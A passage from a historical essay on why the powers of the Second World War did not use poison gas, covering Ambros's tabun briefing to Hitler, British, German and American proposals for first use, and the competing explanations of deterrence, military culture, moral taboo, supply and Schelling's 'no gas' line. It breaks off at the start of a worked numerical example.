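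His point about patents was weaker. IG Farben's patent on tabun was secret, so it was no evidence that other countries knew about the gas. Dinan argues that Ambros, as a director of the company, must have known the patent was secret, and he probably did, though Hitler may not have. Ambros's appeal to patents is the strongest evidence that he was at least careless with the truth.

### Error, deception or a decision already made

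Dinan leaves open whether Ambros believed what he said, but leans towards deception. He also suggests that Speer brought Ambros to the conference so that the two of them could persuade Hitler together. No known document or private remark from the time supports this. Walters admits that it would also have been out of character for Ambros, who had used concentration camp labour without visible scruples.

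Ambros's statements in court are a better reason to doubt the deception theory. If he had lied to Hitler to prevent gas warfare, he had good reason to say so at Nuremberg. Speer had told his own judges that he once planned to kill Hitler with poison gas, so a defendant could claim to have worked against Hitler. Ambros instead insisted that he had given an objective technical opinion. He might have kept quiet because other Germans would have considered him a traitor, but this seems a fairly weak motive with years in prison at stake.

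An honest mistake, perhaps with some deliberate exaggeration, fits the evidence better. Ambros knew that the basic chemistry was old, that Lange and von Krueger had published on toxic phosphorus compounds, and that Germany's enemies had large chemical industries and good chemists. It would have been reckless to assure Hitler that none of them had found what Schrader had come across while looking for an insecticide. Ambros would have taken the blame if he had been wrong, so he had a selfish reason to overstate what the Allies knew, even if he had no moral objection to gas.

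Ambros's motives matter less if Hitler had already decided against using gas. By Ambros's account, Hitler did not want to use it when the conference began. Dinan likewise writes that Hitler resisted pressure from other Nazi leaders and insisted that he would use tabun only in reply to a gas attack. Hitler had also just learned that German stocks were far below what the General Staff considered necessary. He would have had these reasons for restraint even if Ambros had told him that the Allies knew nothing about tabun.

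The Allies also didn't need a nerve agent to retaliate. David Moore, a toxicologist who had worked for the US Army, suggested in Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017) that Hitler expected retaliation, even if it was not in kind. Ambros's warning most likely reinforced a decision Hitler had already made for other reasons. The warning could have mattered more later, when Hitler's position was desperate and the people around him were still asking him to use gas, but testimony about one hour in May 1943 can't show whether it did.

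### What secrecy did

Churchill and Roosevelt made their threats in public because a threat can only influence someone who knows about it. Germany never told the Allies about tabun, so tabun cannot have deterred them from using gas. If they held back partly because they feared German retaliation, they were thinking of mustard and phosgene. Keeping tabun secret would have helped Germany mainly in a surprise attack, which Hitler never ordered.

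The secrecy on both sides also left Germany unable to check its suspicions. Asking directly whether the Allies had tabun would have risked revealing it to them. Ambros had to guess from old articles, patents and the size of foreign chemical industries, and it was safer for him to guess too high. Hitler may therefore have had one more reason for caution because of an Allied nerve agent that did not exist, while the real German one did not deter the Allies, who did not know about it. If Dinan is right about the missing journal articles, Allied censors accidentally added to Germany's suspicions while trying to keep insecticide research from the enemy.

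## Occasions on which leaders considered using gas

Senior officers and politicians in Britain, Germany and the United States discussed starting gas warfare several times between 1940 and 1945. Minutes and staff papers survive from the British and American discussions, so historians can usually tell who proposed what and why each proposal was dropped. For Germany, historians rely much more on what a few men said after the war, when most of them had a reason to present themselves as opponents of gas.

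### Britain's plan for a German landing, 1940

In April 1940, even before France fell, British army and air staff officers warned that the policy of using gas only in retaliation might change "when the gloves are really off", according to The Herald, a Scottish newspaper.

The threat of invasion soon made the use of gas a practical question. In May Churchill told his cabinet that Britain should not hesitate to contaminate its own beaches with gas if this would help, as Iddon recounts in *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn't Happen*. "We have the right to do what we like with our own territory," he said. This was a poor legal argument, because the Geneva Protocol made no exception for a country's own soil and Germany had kept its promise not to use gas.

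In June, General Sir John Dill, the new head of the British army, formally proposed using mustard gas, according to Harris and Paxman's *A Higher Form of Killing*. He thought troops crowded onto a beach would be an excellent target. Officers on his own staff objected that Britain would lose the moral advantage of keeping its word in return for a small tactical gain, and that German retaliation would be very serious in such a densely populated country. Dill withdrew the proposal.

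Churchill took up the idea anyway. In a memo of 30 June, quoted in The Independent's *Churchill's secret chemical war*, he wrote that if the Germans got ashore there could be "no better points for application of mustard". He saw no need to wait for Germany to use gas first, but he left the final decision to the Cabinet. According to Aspects of History's *Churchill and Mustard Gas*, a draft directive of 24 June to the RAF commander in Northern Ireland already covered gas attacks on German troops and any Irish Republican Army members supporting them.

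In a minute of 28 September, however, Churchill wanted plans for retaliating against German civilians on the largest possible scale, but added, "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply." The minute appears in the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940). He may have changed his mind as an invasion became less likely that year, or he may never have thought of gassing invaders on a British beach as "beginning" a gas war, which would fit his remark about British territory.

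In October 1940, British intelligence chiefs thought Germany was well prepared for gas warfare. Cavendish-Bentinck, Stephens and colleagues (1940) wrote that Germany's decision to use gas would probably depend on whether it expected Britain to retaliate more effectively. If Germany doubted this, it might use gas as the main surprise in an invasion. They probably overestimated Germany's preparations, since Kleber and Birdsell found that it had no appreciable quantity of gas or gas troops early in the war.

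The 1940 plan lapsed because the Germans never landed. Dill withdrew his paper because his staff objected on grounds of morality and Britain's pledge, but their objections didn't stop Churchill. It therefore seems quite likely that Britain would have used gas first if German troops had established themselves ashore that summer.

### Churchill's request of July 1944

In the spring of 1944 Churchill wanted fewer people making gas. The Inter-Services Committee on Chemical Warfare advised him to wait until after the Normandy landings, and he agreed to return to the matter thirty days after they began. On 6 July, when the thirty days ended, he asked his military advisers to study a gas attack on Germany.

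The main reason was a new weapon, the V-1 flying bomb, which Germany began launching at England about a week after the landings. The historian Barton Bernstein's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985) puts the toll at 2,700 dead, 10,000 injured and more than 200,000 homes damaged.

Churchill also expected something worse, the V-2 rocket. Intelligence estimates put its warhead at three to seven tons, when it was actually about one, and officials feared that a single rocket could cause up to 4,000 casualties, according to Jones and Lewis (1987), in *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs*. (R. V. Jones was head of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry during the war.)

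Ulf Schmidt reconstructs the British debate from archive files in a chapter of *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017). The planning staff had already advised against gas, and Churchill wanted "sensible people" to look at it again. He said he would use it only if it were "life or death for us" or would shorten the war by a year. He expected to need to persuade Stalin and Roosevelt, but told his advisers to ignore that problem for now.

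He also told them to ignore morality. He argued that everyone had used gas in the last war, and that everyone now bombed cities, which people had then considered forbidden. He compared the change to fashions in the length of skirts. He was reasonable to point out how inconsistent wartime morality had become, but he did not mention the Geneva Protocol, which Britain had joined since the last war.

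On 18 July Churchill suggested to the War Cabinet's committee on the V-weapons that Britain threaten to use gas against Germany if it launched the rockets. Jones, who was present, recalled that several people spoke firmly against the idea and nobody supported it. This detail relies partly on his memory more than forty years later.

The Chiefs of Staff had their answer ready on 26 July. They believed Britain and the United States had enough gas for a very heavy first attack, but they advised against it for several reasons:

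- Gas attacks would take aircraft away from the conventional bombing of German industry and cities, which the planners thought more effective.
- Germany would retaliate immediately, mainly against London. After five years of war the public might resent suffering that the government could have avoided.
- Gas might help the armies break through in France, but it could also slow their advance, disrupt civilian labour and turn the population against them.
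- Germany might take revenge on Allied prisoners, for instance by making them work in contaminated areas.
- The Allies did not have enough gas in the Far East to fight a gas war there at the same time.

General Hastings Ismay, one of Churchill's closest military advisers, added a political argument on 28 July. He agreed that Britain could drop far more gas on Germany than Germany could drop on Britain. But he thought the German authorities would have little trouble controlling their "cowed" population, while the British public was much freer to complain.

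Churchill replied the next day that he was "not at all convinced by this negative report". But he gave way, saying that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

The military arguments almost certainly decided the matter. Julian Lewis' *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013) stresses that the reply excluded moral considerations entirely, as Churchill had asked. Practical doubts about handling gas may also have had some influence, as Bernstein suggests in *Poison Gas*, an answer to a reader's letter. Churchill's complaint about parsons suggests that he had also met moral objections. Some of his advisers may have found military reasons for a conclusion they also preferred on other grounds, though their papers can't show this.

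Schmidt also raises the possibility that the Chiefs exaggerated how ready they were, so that Churchill would believe gas was available in an emergency while they argued against using it at that point. But officers who wanted to stop him could have told him there wasn't enough gas. It seems at least as likely that the Chiefs believed their own figures.

The Chiefs also briefly brought up anthrax in their reply, telling Churchill that no anthrax bombs were available. In 1981 a BBC report claimed that he had wanted to use anthrax against Germany, but Jones and Lewis point out that he asked only about gas in his minutes of 6 and 25 July 1944. Bernstein thinks Churchill might have been tempted to use anthrax if there had been plenty of bombs. Jones and Lewis reject this, citing Churchill's statements earlier in 1944 that the bombs Britain had ordered were for retaliation.

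British officials did raise the law in a smaller dispute around the time of the Normandy landings. Eisenhower, the Allied commander, intended to use white phosphorus, which produces smoke, starts fires and causes severe burns. The British military chiefs worried that using it mainly against people might violate the Protocol and give Germany a reason to reply with gas. Eisenhower refused to change his plans. The first assault was over by the time the question reached Churchill on 21 June, and he apparently decided not to take it up with Roosevelt.

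### Germany and the Normandy landings

The landings were probably Germany's best opportunity to use gas. Kleber and Birdsell think gas would have been "decidedly to Germany's advantage" in defending the coast. According to American Heritage, an American army expert estimated after the war that it could have delayed the invasion by six months, giving Germany more time to develop the V-weapons.

No German paper like Churchill's minute seems to have surfaced for the landings in France. Allied intelligence had reported gas stocks there, but Kleber and Birdsell write that Allied troops found none until they reached Germany. If so, German commanders on the coast could not have fired gas shells on the first day even if Hitler had ordered it. The earlier decision to leave the munitions in Germany was therefore the one that mattered, and it is unclear whether anyone made it with an invasion in mind.

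German leaders later gave practical reasons for not using gas. They feared that Allied aircraft would attack German cities with gas, and they had no large stock of protective clothing. According to Iddon, Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, said at Nuremberg that the army relied too heavily on horses. An Allied gas attack would have crippled the horses that pulled its supplies. This is only a defendant's testimony, but it deserves some credit because it did not make him look humane.

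Kleber and Birdsell write that the German high command also expected international outrage if Germany started a gas war. They doubt that this prospect would have mattered much if gas had looked militarily useful, which is easy to believe given how Germany behaved elsewhere.

### The pressure from Ley, Goebbels and Bormann

Ambros, who had briefed Hitler on gas in May 1943, testified that the question of using it came up again in August 1944. By then the Allies were breaking out of Normandy and the Soviet army had reached Poland. Speer called Ambros in because "the people who wanted gas warfare", meaning Ley, Goebbels and Bormann, had proposed it again.

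Ambros said that he gave the same technical opinion as before, that Speer agreed with him, and that they were again able to prevent the use of gas. But he also testified that he never spoke to Hitler after May 1943, so at best he knew what he and Speer had said to each other. He could not have known first-hand whether their conversation affected Hitler's decision.

Speer also described this pressure. He told the Nuremberg tribunal in 1946 that Ley and Goebbels were discussing tabun and sarin, which he had learned from their associates. He said sensible army officers thought gas warfare was insane because the Allies controlled the air. In his memoirs, he added that Ley, a chemist by training, had urged him in the autumn of 1944 to persuade Hitler that it was time to use the new gas.

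These three men may well have wanted to use gas. None of them would have had to plan or fight a gas war, and all favoured extreme measures in 1944. But they were also convenient to blame, because two were dead before the trials began and the third, Bormann, was missing. It is uncertain how far they pressed the idea and whether they ever put a definite plan to Hitler.

Speer also claimed to have cut off the ingredients for nerve agents in November 1944. Tabun production ended in January 1945, which fits his claim fairly well. But bombing had damaged the chemical industry and the Soviet army was approaching the plant, so production would probably have ended around then anyway.

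### The Soviet front

Speer's memoirs also contain the most direct story about using gas against the Soviet Union. Speer wrote that at a military conference in the autumn of 1944, Hitler suggested that gas might stop the Soviet advance. Hitler speculated that Britain and the United States would tolerate it because they too wanted to keep the Soviet army out of central Europe. Nobody at the conference agreed, and Hitler did not raise the subject again.

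If the story is true, Hitler was not firmly opposed to using gas first, but he worried about whether the Western Allies would retaliate. He had good reason to expect this, since Churchill had threatened it in May 1942. Iddon suggests that this threat may have saved many Soviet soldiers. He bases his argument partly on the mistaken claim that the Soviet Union had no chemical weapons programme of its own, though it did lack bombers that could easily have reached German cities.

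Within days of Churchill's threat, John Tinker, a Labour member of parliament, wrote to him to recommend answering with explosives instead of gas, according to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre. When Britain repeated its warning in April 1943, Dunn (1943), in *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*, recorded that President Roosevelt thought a statement of his own would serve "no useful purpose" at that point. Roosevelt issued one less than six weeks later.

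### The last months in Germany

After the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, Goebbels reportedly urged Hitler to renounce the Geneva Conventions, which protected prisoners and the wounded. Renouncing them would not have released Germany from its promise not to use gas, which it had made under a separate treaty, the Geneva Protocol. But a government willing to give up protection for its own captured soldiers would have had one less reason to avoid gas.

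Hitler consulted his commanders, and documents from the Nuremberg trials record their advice. Admiral Dönitz, the head of the navy, saw no military advantage in renouncing the Conventions. He thought it better to do whatever seemed necessary without announcing it. General Jodl's operations staff agreed that renouncing them would do more harm than good, arguing that it would make Germany look guilty, while formally keeping its obligations need not restrict how it fought.

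German commanders raised the law mainly out of concern for appearances. They advised Hitler to keep the treaties while acknowledging, at least among themselves, that Germany might break them. Hitler took their advice, and Germany never formally renounced the Conventions.

Meanwhile the high command was moving gas munitions away from the advancing armies, mostly by rail and water, using transport that Germany badly needed. In early February German troops briefly retook the Dyhernfurth site so that technicians could dispose of the tabun still in its tanks. Commanders who intended to use gas would presumably have kept it close to the front. Moving it preserved the option of using it later, but also kept tabun secret and reduced the risk that a captured or damaged depot would start a gas war by accident.

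British intelligence officers concluded on 23 April 1945 that Germany seemed unwilling and unprepared to start using gas, according to Schmidt's chapter in Friedrich and colleagues. They still thought Hitler might "recklessly order its use" at the very end. He killed himself a week later without giving the order.

In the meantime, the Allies had turned down a request to threaten Germany with gas unless it stopped gassing Jews. The Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, a Jewish activist group in the United States, made the request in a letter to the American Joint Chiefs of Staff on 16 September 1944, according to Moon's *Pressing at the Limits*. The Committee pointed out that Roosevelt had promised to retaliate for gas attacks on civilians as well as soldiers.

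This was a fair reading of his words, but the Joint Chiefs replied that the matter was outside their responsibility. They did not have to decide whether the threat would have worked or whether it would have endangered Allied soldiers and civilians.

### American proposals before 1945

American leaders began arguing about gas soon after Pearl Harbor. Cordell Hull, the Secretary of State, wanted the United States to announce that it would observe the ban on gas, although it had never ratified the Protocol. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, objected that this would delay gas production and make the country look weak. He thought only fear of retaliation would deter the enemy, and that it was best to say nothing. Roosevelt made his first public threat of retaliation a few months later.

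Roosevelt strongly objected to gas on moral grounds. In 1937 he vetoed a bill that would only have renamed the Chemical Warfare Service the Chemical Corps, and called the use of chemicals in war "inhuman". His opposition discouraged many officers from even planning for first use.

General Porter of the Chemical Warfare Service asked the army in December 1943 to start using gas against Japan, after American forces had suffered more than 3,400 casualties in the four-day battle for the island of Tarawa. He argued that it would shorten the war and save American lives, and that Japan could not retaliate because the United States controlled the air. A few newspapers agreed, but about three quarters of Americans opposed using gas first.

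General Thomas Handy of the army's Operations Division turned Porter down. He warned that if the United States used gas in the Pacific, Germany might use it against the coming invasion of France. According to American Heritage, the army's reasons were mainly military rather than moral. Handy's argument was good in 1943, but it would apply only while Germany was still fighting.

### Iwo Jima and Okinawa

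American officers discussed what gas could do on a small island, but there is no good evidence that a plan to use it on Iwo Jima, which marines invaded in February 1945, reached President Roosevelt. According to a popular story, repeated in a post on the blog Chicago Boyz, he personally vetoed such a plan. The story seems to go back to a 1963 memoir by Stanley Lovell, who had run research for the American wartime intelligence service. Kleber and Birdsell's official history records no such veto.

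American losses on Iwo Jima made gas more attractive. A 1945 magazine article, *Should we gas the Japs?*, put them at 4,189 killed and 15,308 wounded, though later counts of the dead are considerably higher. Its author could not understand why the public accepted firebombing Japanese cities but found gas shocking.

General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, later said he had wanted to use gas on Okinawa before the American landing there on 1 April. He believed this would have left the defenders too weak to resist and saved many American lives. He recalled that the main obstacle was Britain's fear that Germany would respond with gas in Europe.

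Most of this rests on Marshall's memory. American Heritage notes that there is no record of him discussing it with Roosevelt. Bernstein (2015) shows that Marshall misremembered another matter from the same year. In 1957 he wrongly told an interviewer that the United States had given Japan a vague warning about the atomic bomb. But his story about Okinawa fits what he definitely proposed two months later.

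### The planned invasion of Japan

By the end of May 1945 Roosevelt was dead and Germany had surrendered, which removed two of the main obstacles to using gas. The battle for Okinawa was still going on and would kill nearly 12,500 Americans, according to the National WWII Museum. The army expected an invasion of Japan itself to be much worse.

On 29 May Marshall met Stimson and Assistant Secretary of War John McCloy, who took minutes. Marshall proposed using gas against the last pockets of Japanese resistance. He said it was no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers, and that the army did not have to use it against civilians.

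At the same meeting he argued against dropping the atomic bomb on a city without warning. So he was clearly thinking about morality, but he cared more about who would die than about which weapon killed them. The Protocol instead restricts the weapon, forbidding gas even against soldiers but not prohibiting the bombing of cities.

Bernstein has described McCloy's reaction in two ways. In 1985 he counted McCloy as an important supporter of gas, whereas in 2015 he wrote that McCloy and Stimson showed no interest at the meeting. Both could be true, because McCloy might have been willing to reconsider the policy without endorsing Marshall's proposal. Other senior officials also took different views:

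| Official | Position in 1945 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General Stilwell, a former commander in China | In favour, for the invasion | The United States had no legal obligation, and attacking only military targets would avoid any stigma |
| General MacArthur, commander in the Pacific | In favour, at once | Saw no reason to hold back |
| McCloy | Open to a change of policy | Rising casualties might lead the public to demand gas |
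| Admiral Leahy, the President's chief of staff | Against | Roosevelt had promised not to use gas first |
| Admiral King, head of the navy | No recorded reply to Marshall | Had considered gas less effective than explosives |
| General Arnold, head of the army air forces | No recorded reply to Marshall | Had preferred to keep bombing cities |

In early June the Operations Division wrote a paper for Marshall that supported first use. The division argued that gas would save American lives, and that Britain no longer had to fear Germany. It accepted that Japan might retaliate against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea, but thought Japan could do so only to a limited extent.

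They also accepted that using gas would weaken the moral barrier against it, but did not think this mattered because they expected any future enemy to use chemical and biological weapons against the United States on the first day of a war. About 40 percent of Americans now supported using gas, and the authors believed that "a program of education" could persuade many of the rest.

Some officers had also considered how the government might disguise a change of policy. A secret army report warned that the United States probably could not hide its decision for long behind "a framed incident", meaning a false claim that Japan had used gas first. Even people willing to break Roosevelt's promise apparently saw that gas would be easier to justify as retaliation.

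Leahy was the only one of the President's top military advisers to oppose Marshall in writing. He had told Roosevelt in 1944 that gas and germ warfare "would violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of" and the known laws of war. In his reply to Marshall on 20 June 1945, he relied on Roosevelt's pledge not to use gas first. The pledge was not legally binding, but reversing it would have required Truman to repudiate his predecessor in public.

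openDemocracy's *By any means necessary* describes the Chemical Warfare Service's detailed study of gas for the first landings, on the southern island of Kyushu. But the invasion plans did not depend on gas. Marshall's staff suggested that President Truman discuss gas with Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July, since the other Allies might object. According to a briefing paper for the conference, only leaders "on the highest level" could decide to use gas first.

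Marshall apparently never took the proposal to Truman. He considered gas useful but did not claim it was necessary. Japan surrendered in August after the atomic bombings and the Soviet attack on its forces in Manchuria.

In 1966 Kleber and Birdsell dismissed the American proposals as "minor stirrings near the end of the war". They wrote more than a decade before McCloy's minutes became public, and their description now seems wrong, because the supporters of gas included the head of the army and its commander in the Pacific. Bernstein thinks Truman might have agreed to use gas if the fighting had continued into the winter. This is plausible, since the case for gas would have grown stronger with each month of heavy casualties, and Truman had never made Roosevelt's promise himself.

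## Explanations for non-use and how well they fit the evidence

Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for why neither side started a gas war, and it is probably most of the reason. But Britain and Germany had made the same kind of conditional promise about bombing, and fear of retaliation did not make them keep it. Historians and political scientists have therefore looked for what set gas apart, and have suggested military habits, a moral taboo, supply problems, leaders' personal feelings and the simplicity of the rule against gas.

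### Fear of retaliation

If fear of retaliation was decisive, governments should have used gas only against enemies who could not retaliate in kind. This fits the record well. Italy gassed Ethiopians and Japan gassed Chinese troops, and neither victim could respond with gas on any scale. Both countries then fought Britain and the United States without using gas on them.

Japan is the better test, because its army clearly had no objection to gas. SIPRI's *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history of chemical and biological warfare, records that the Japanese Army General Staff asked to start using gas during the Marianas campaign of 1944, but General Tojo, the prime minister, refused. Japan's cities were poorly protected against gas and would be within easy reach of American bombers once the Marianas fell.

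The timing of the American debate fits too, since Marshall proposed using gas three weeks after Germany surrendered.

*Norms and Deterrence*, by the political scientists Price and Tannenwald, counts the Pacific as evidence against the deterrence explanation, because the United States held back even though Japan posed no threat of retaliation. This seems too strong for most of the war, since American planners worried that Germany would retaliate in Europe and, later, that Japan might retaliate against civilians in China. The Pacific was a clean test only from May to August 1945, after Germany surrendered, and the war ended before anyone asked Truman whether to use gas. Price and Tannenwald have better cases in later wars, such as Korea and Algeria, but the norm against gas may have been weaker in 1940 than in the 1950s.

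EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied gas policy, describes enemy use as the only possible trigger for Allied use. That was the declared policy, but Churchill and Marshall wanted to depart from it, and fear of retaliation against London helped stop Churchill in 1944.

Fear of retaliation alone can't easily explain why countries held back gas but not bombing. Incendiary raids killed enormous numbers of people, and they went ahead even though everyone knew the enemy could respond with more raids. Something else must have made the fear a stronger deterrent for gas.

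### Armies with no place for gas

Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, attributes the difference to the culture of each armed service, meaning its shared beliefs about the right way to fight. He argues that this culture shapes what officers plan for and how they interpret confusing events. Officers will treat an accident involving a forbidden weapon as a deliberate enemy attack and press for a response if the weapon suits their culture, but will play the accident down if it doesn't.

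He compares three kinds of warfare that Britain and Germany had both promised to limit:

- **Submarine attacks on civilian ships.** On the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* and killed 112 people, despite strict orders and a clear evening. German submariners had trained to attack enemy trade aggressively. The British navy thought little of that kind of warfare, and a British submarine with a strong incentive to torpedo the German liner *Bremen* let it go.
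- **Bombing of civilians.** The RAF believed that heavy bombing could win a war by breaking the enemy's morale. After German aircraft bombed London by accident in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin.
- **Gas.** British army officers remembered gas as a nuisance that brought civilian chemists onto the battlefield, and they tended to look down on technical specialists. The German army relied on fast movement, which gas would have slowed.

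Either side could have used plenty of incidents as a reason to begin gas warfare. When Polish mustard mines killed German soldiers at Jasło in 1939, the German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. General Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the deaths as propaganda. In the summer of 1941, German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard wounds. The army conceded that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb, and took no action.

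The British behaved similarly. In late 1940 the War Office heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia. It refused to threaten retaliation and told its commander in the Middle East not to publicize the matter even if Italy used gas.

At Anzio in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied store of gas munitions and the gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him. (This story comes from a British official's later account, so it is weaker evidence than the military files.)

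Legro's theory predicts the outcome in all seven of his cases, while the traditional view that armed forces always push for escalation predicts only three. But he didn't test his theory against fear of retaliation, because his article is about accidents, not deliberate decisions. This is a serious gap, since a government that feared a gas war would have hushed up the same incidents. The War Office's own reason for keeping quiet in 1940 was that a threat it might not carry out would show Germany that Britain feared gas. In 1942 the British army preferred to ignore Japanese gas attacks in China because India was vulnerable.

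Legro replies that the Chiefs of Staff still would not accept the evidence against Japan in 1944, when India was no longer at risk. This is a fair point in favour of the cultural explanation. But accepting the evidence would have put pressure on the Chiefs to retaliate, and they did not have enough gas in the Far East to fight a gas war.

Culture helps explain why the British Chiefs of Staff preferred high explosives and incendiaries in 1944, and why so few officers pressed for gas. It explains less well why Dill and Marshall, who headed their armies, wanted to use gas. It also fits poorly with the size of the German programme. Legro's later essay, *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000), gives a more mixed account of Germany. Many of Germany's newest agents were not in usable munitions when the war began, conventional attacks succeeded without them, and raw materials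 then ran short. Legro adds that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the armed forces.

### A moral and legal taboo

Richard Price has argued in several works that a taboo against gas helped prevent its use. If the taboo was decisive, we would expect leaders to have treated gas differently from equally cruel weapons, and to have refrained even when using it would have been safe and useful.

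Price and Tannenwald argue that fear of retaliation depended partly on the taboo against gas. They start from an account that most historians already accept, in which threats, moral and legal objections, and lack of preparation all contributed to restraint. In their view, armies were unprepared because moral and legal opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. They also argue that leaders feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with incendiaries because politicians had spent decades describing gas as a special kind of horror, so starting a gas war looked like crossing a line in a way that a larger bombing raid did not.

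They also think the taboo owed much to luck. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 accepted a ban on gas shells, which did not yet exist, largely because they thought it unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies and gas officers exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding, which helped the people who wanted to ban it. Each new ban could then be presented as a repetition of an old one. In the American Legion's *The World's Red Line*, a popular version of the argument, Price traces the bans largely to fear of what gas could do to civilians.

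The American evidence supports him best. Roosevelt and Leahy both objected to gas on moral grounds, and Marshall felt he had to argue that it was no less humane than flamethrowers. American troops were already burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves without needing the President's permission.

A 1944 survey suggests that the taboo among ordinary soldiers covered first use of gas but not retaliation. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses the answers of a representative sample of enlisted men in Hawaii. Only 24 percent wanted to use gas first against Japan, but another 67 percent supported using it in retaliation, which was roughly the policy Roosevelt had announced. Most soldiers opposed first use, about the same share as in the American public, even though the war was brutal and Japan had used gas in China. Soldiers who had experienced tear gas in training were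 less willing to use chemical weapons.

The British evidence fits the taboo explanation less well. Churchill told his advisers to leave morality out of their assessment of gas, and their written reply did so. The taboo explains German behaviour even less well. Price and Tannenwald argue that it applied mainly between countries that regarded each other as civilised, and that Italy justified gassing Ethiopians by calling them uncivilised. The Nazi government regarded the Soviet population as subhuman and starved millions of Soviet prisoners to death, so a taboo that protected only "civilised" enemies would not have protected the Red Army. Yet Germany did not gas it. Fear of Soviet and British retaliation explains that restraint much better.

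### Horses, railways and protective clothing

A simpler possibility is that armies were unable to fight a gas war. If so, they should have become more willing to start one as their stocks grew and their protection improved.

A shortage of gas explains non-use reasonably well in the early years of the war. Germany had little gas in 1939, and neither Britain nor the United States could have kept up a long campaign in 1942. Shortage explains the later years less well, because in 1944 the British Chiefs of Staff believed they had enough gas for a very heavy attack on Germany but advised against it.

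Kleber and Birdsell judge that Germany's gas stock was eventually large enough for defence, but that the railways were close to collapse and industry might not have been able to replace what the army used. Yet in 1945 Germany gave its gas munitions top priority for scarce transport to move them away from the front, so it could probably have found trains to bring gas forward a year earlier if its leaders had wanted to.

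Göring's point about horses is a more specific version of the argument. Germany invaded the Soviet Union with more than 600,000 horses, mostly to pull guns and supplies. A mask could protect a horse's lungs, but mustard gas on a road or pasture would still have burned its skin and legs. The argument is stronger for the western front, where the British and American armies moved mainly by truck and would have suffered far less than Germany. It is weaker for the eastern front because the Soviet army also depended heavily on horses.

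Supply and protection are probably best understood as part of the fear of retaliation, because an army with vulnerable horses and too little protective clothing has more to lose when the enemy retaliates.

### Leaders who disliked gas

A mustard gas attack near Ypres partly blinded Hitler on the night of 13–14 October 1918, and he was in hospital when he heard that Germany had surrendered. Pruitt (2017), in *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas During WWII*, finds little or no solid evidence that this experience led him to keep gas off the battlefield, although the story is popular because it seems to explain why he did so.

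Kleber and Birdsell list Hitler's personal dislike of gas as a constant influence on German policy, but they don't say how they know this. He may have had a horror of gas as a battlefield weapon and no objection to murdering civilians with it. But Speer's story about the autumn of 1944, if true, suggests that any such horror was fairly weak.

Roosevelt's dislike is much better documented, and it clearly discouraged American planning for first use. Churchill had no such aversion. In a 1919 memo he complained of "squeamishness" about gas, though he was thinking partly of non-lethal gases. Britain still did not use gas, because Churchill's military advisers opposed him, so a leader's aversion was not necessary for restraint.

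### The official American history

Kleber and Birdsell doubt that anyone can identify all the reasons gas was not used, and conclude that the reasons differed between countries and changed during the war. The table shows the main ones they give.

| Country | Early in the war | Later in the war |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Gas would have slowed its advances, and it had little gas | The Allies controlled the air, and German transport was failing |
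| Britain | German bombers could reach its cities, and it could not retaliate heavily | It was attacking, and its economy was already overstretched |
| United States | Its enemies were better prepared for war | It was winning without gas |
| Japan | It was advancing against little resistance | It lacked shipping, and American bombers threatened its cities |

They also list some influences that did not change, including Roosevelt's policy and Britain's belief that the Geneva Protocol forbade it to start a gas war.

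This account fits the facts better than any single cause, partly because it combines so many causes that it is hard to think of a wartime decision that could refute it. But it does contain a useful general claim, that the country with the best reason to start using gas was often the one least able to withstand retaliation. Armies thought of gas mainly as a weapon for defence or for a static front, so the side that might have gained from it was usually losing, and the losing side usually faced an enemy with more aircraft. Britain in 1940 and Germany in 1944 were both in this position.

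The evidence about German thinking also comes from fewer people than the number of books suggests. Kleber and Birdsell, SIPRI and Legro all used a study that General Hermann Ochsner, the wartime commander of Germany's chemical troops, wrote for the US Army after the war. SIPRI points out that it was one man's view, though he was not writing for the public. When all three agree that German officers thought gas unsuited to fast operations, or feared a Soviet gas attack, their agreement is not quite independent confirmation.

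### "No gas" as a line

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling suggested why a limit on gas could last when a limit on bombing failed. He pointed out that "no gas" is a simple rule that enemies can recognise without negotiating, while "some gas" would raise questions about how much, where and against whom. Once one side had used a little, neither would have had an obvious place to stop.

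The three promises that Legro compares support this. The rules on bombing and submarines allowed the weapon but restricted its targets. A bomber crew that missed a factory might hit houses, and a submarine captain had to identify ships through a periscope. The side under attack could not tell a mistake from a change of policy. The rule on gas did not depend on the target, so the side under attack only had to establish whether someone had used gas.

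Even that was sometimes difficult, as the Soviet cases of 1941 showed. The line was also not perfectly clear, since the British worried that using white phosphorus against soldiers might cross it. In 1922, the experts at the Washington conference had predicted that such doubts would give either side an excuse to start using gas. Those excuses did arise, but no one acted on them.

Schelling's argument explains why restraint could be stable once both sides wanted it. It doesn't explain why they wanted it, and a government that expected to win a gas war would have used gas however clear the line against it was. Combined with fear of retaliation, the argument partly explains why restraint held for gas but not for bombing. Governments could believe that any use of gas would start a gas war, whereas each step in the bombing campaign looked like a fairly small increase on the last.

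### A worked example

Germany feared an Allied nerve agent that did not exist. A simple calculation with invented numbers helps show when such a fear would matter.

Suppose a government expects to gain 30 from using gas first. The enemy is certain to reply with mustard gas, which would cost the government 25. If the enemy also has nerve agents, the reply would cost a further 40. Let q be the chance, in the government's own judgement, that the enemy has them. Using gas pays only if

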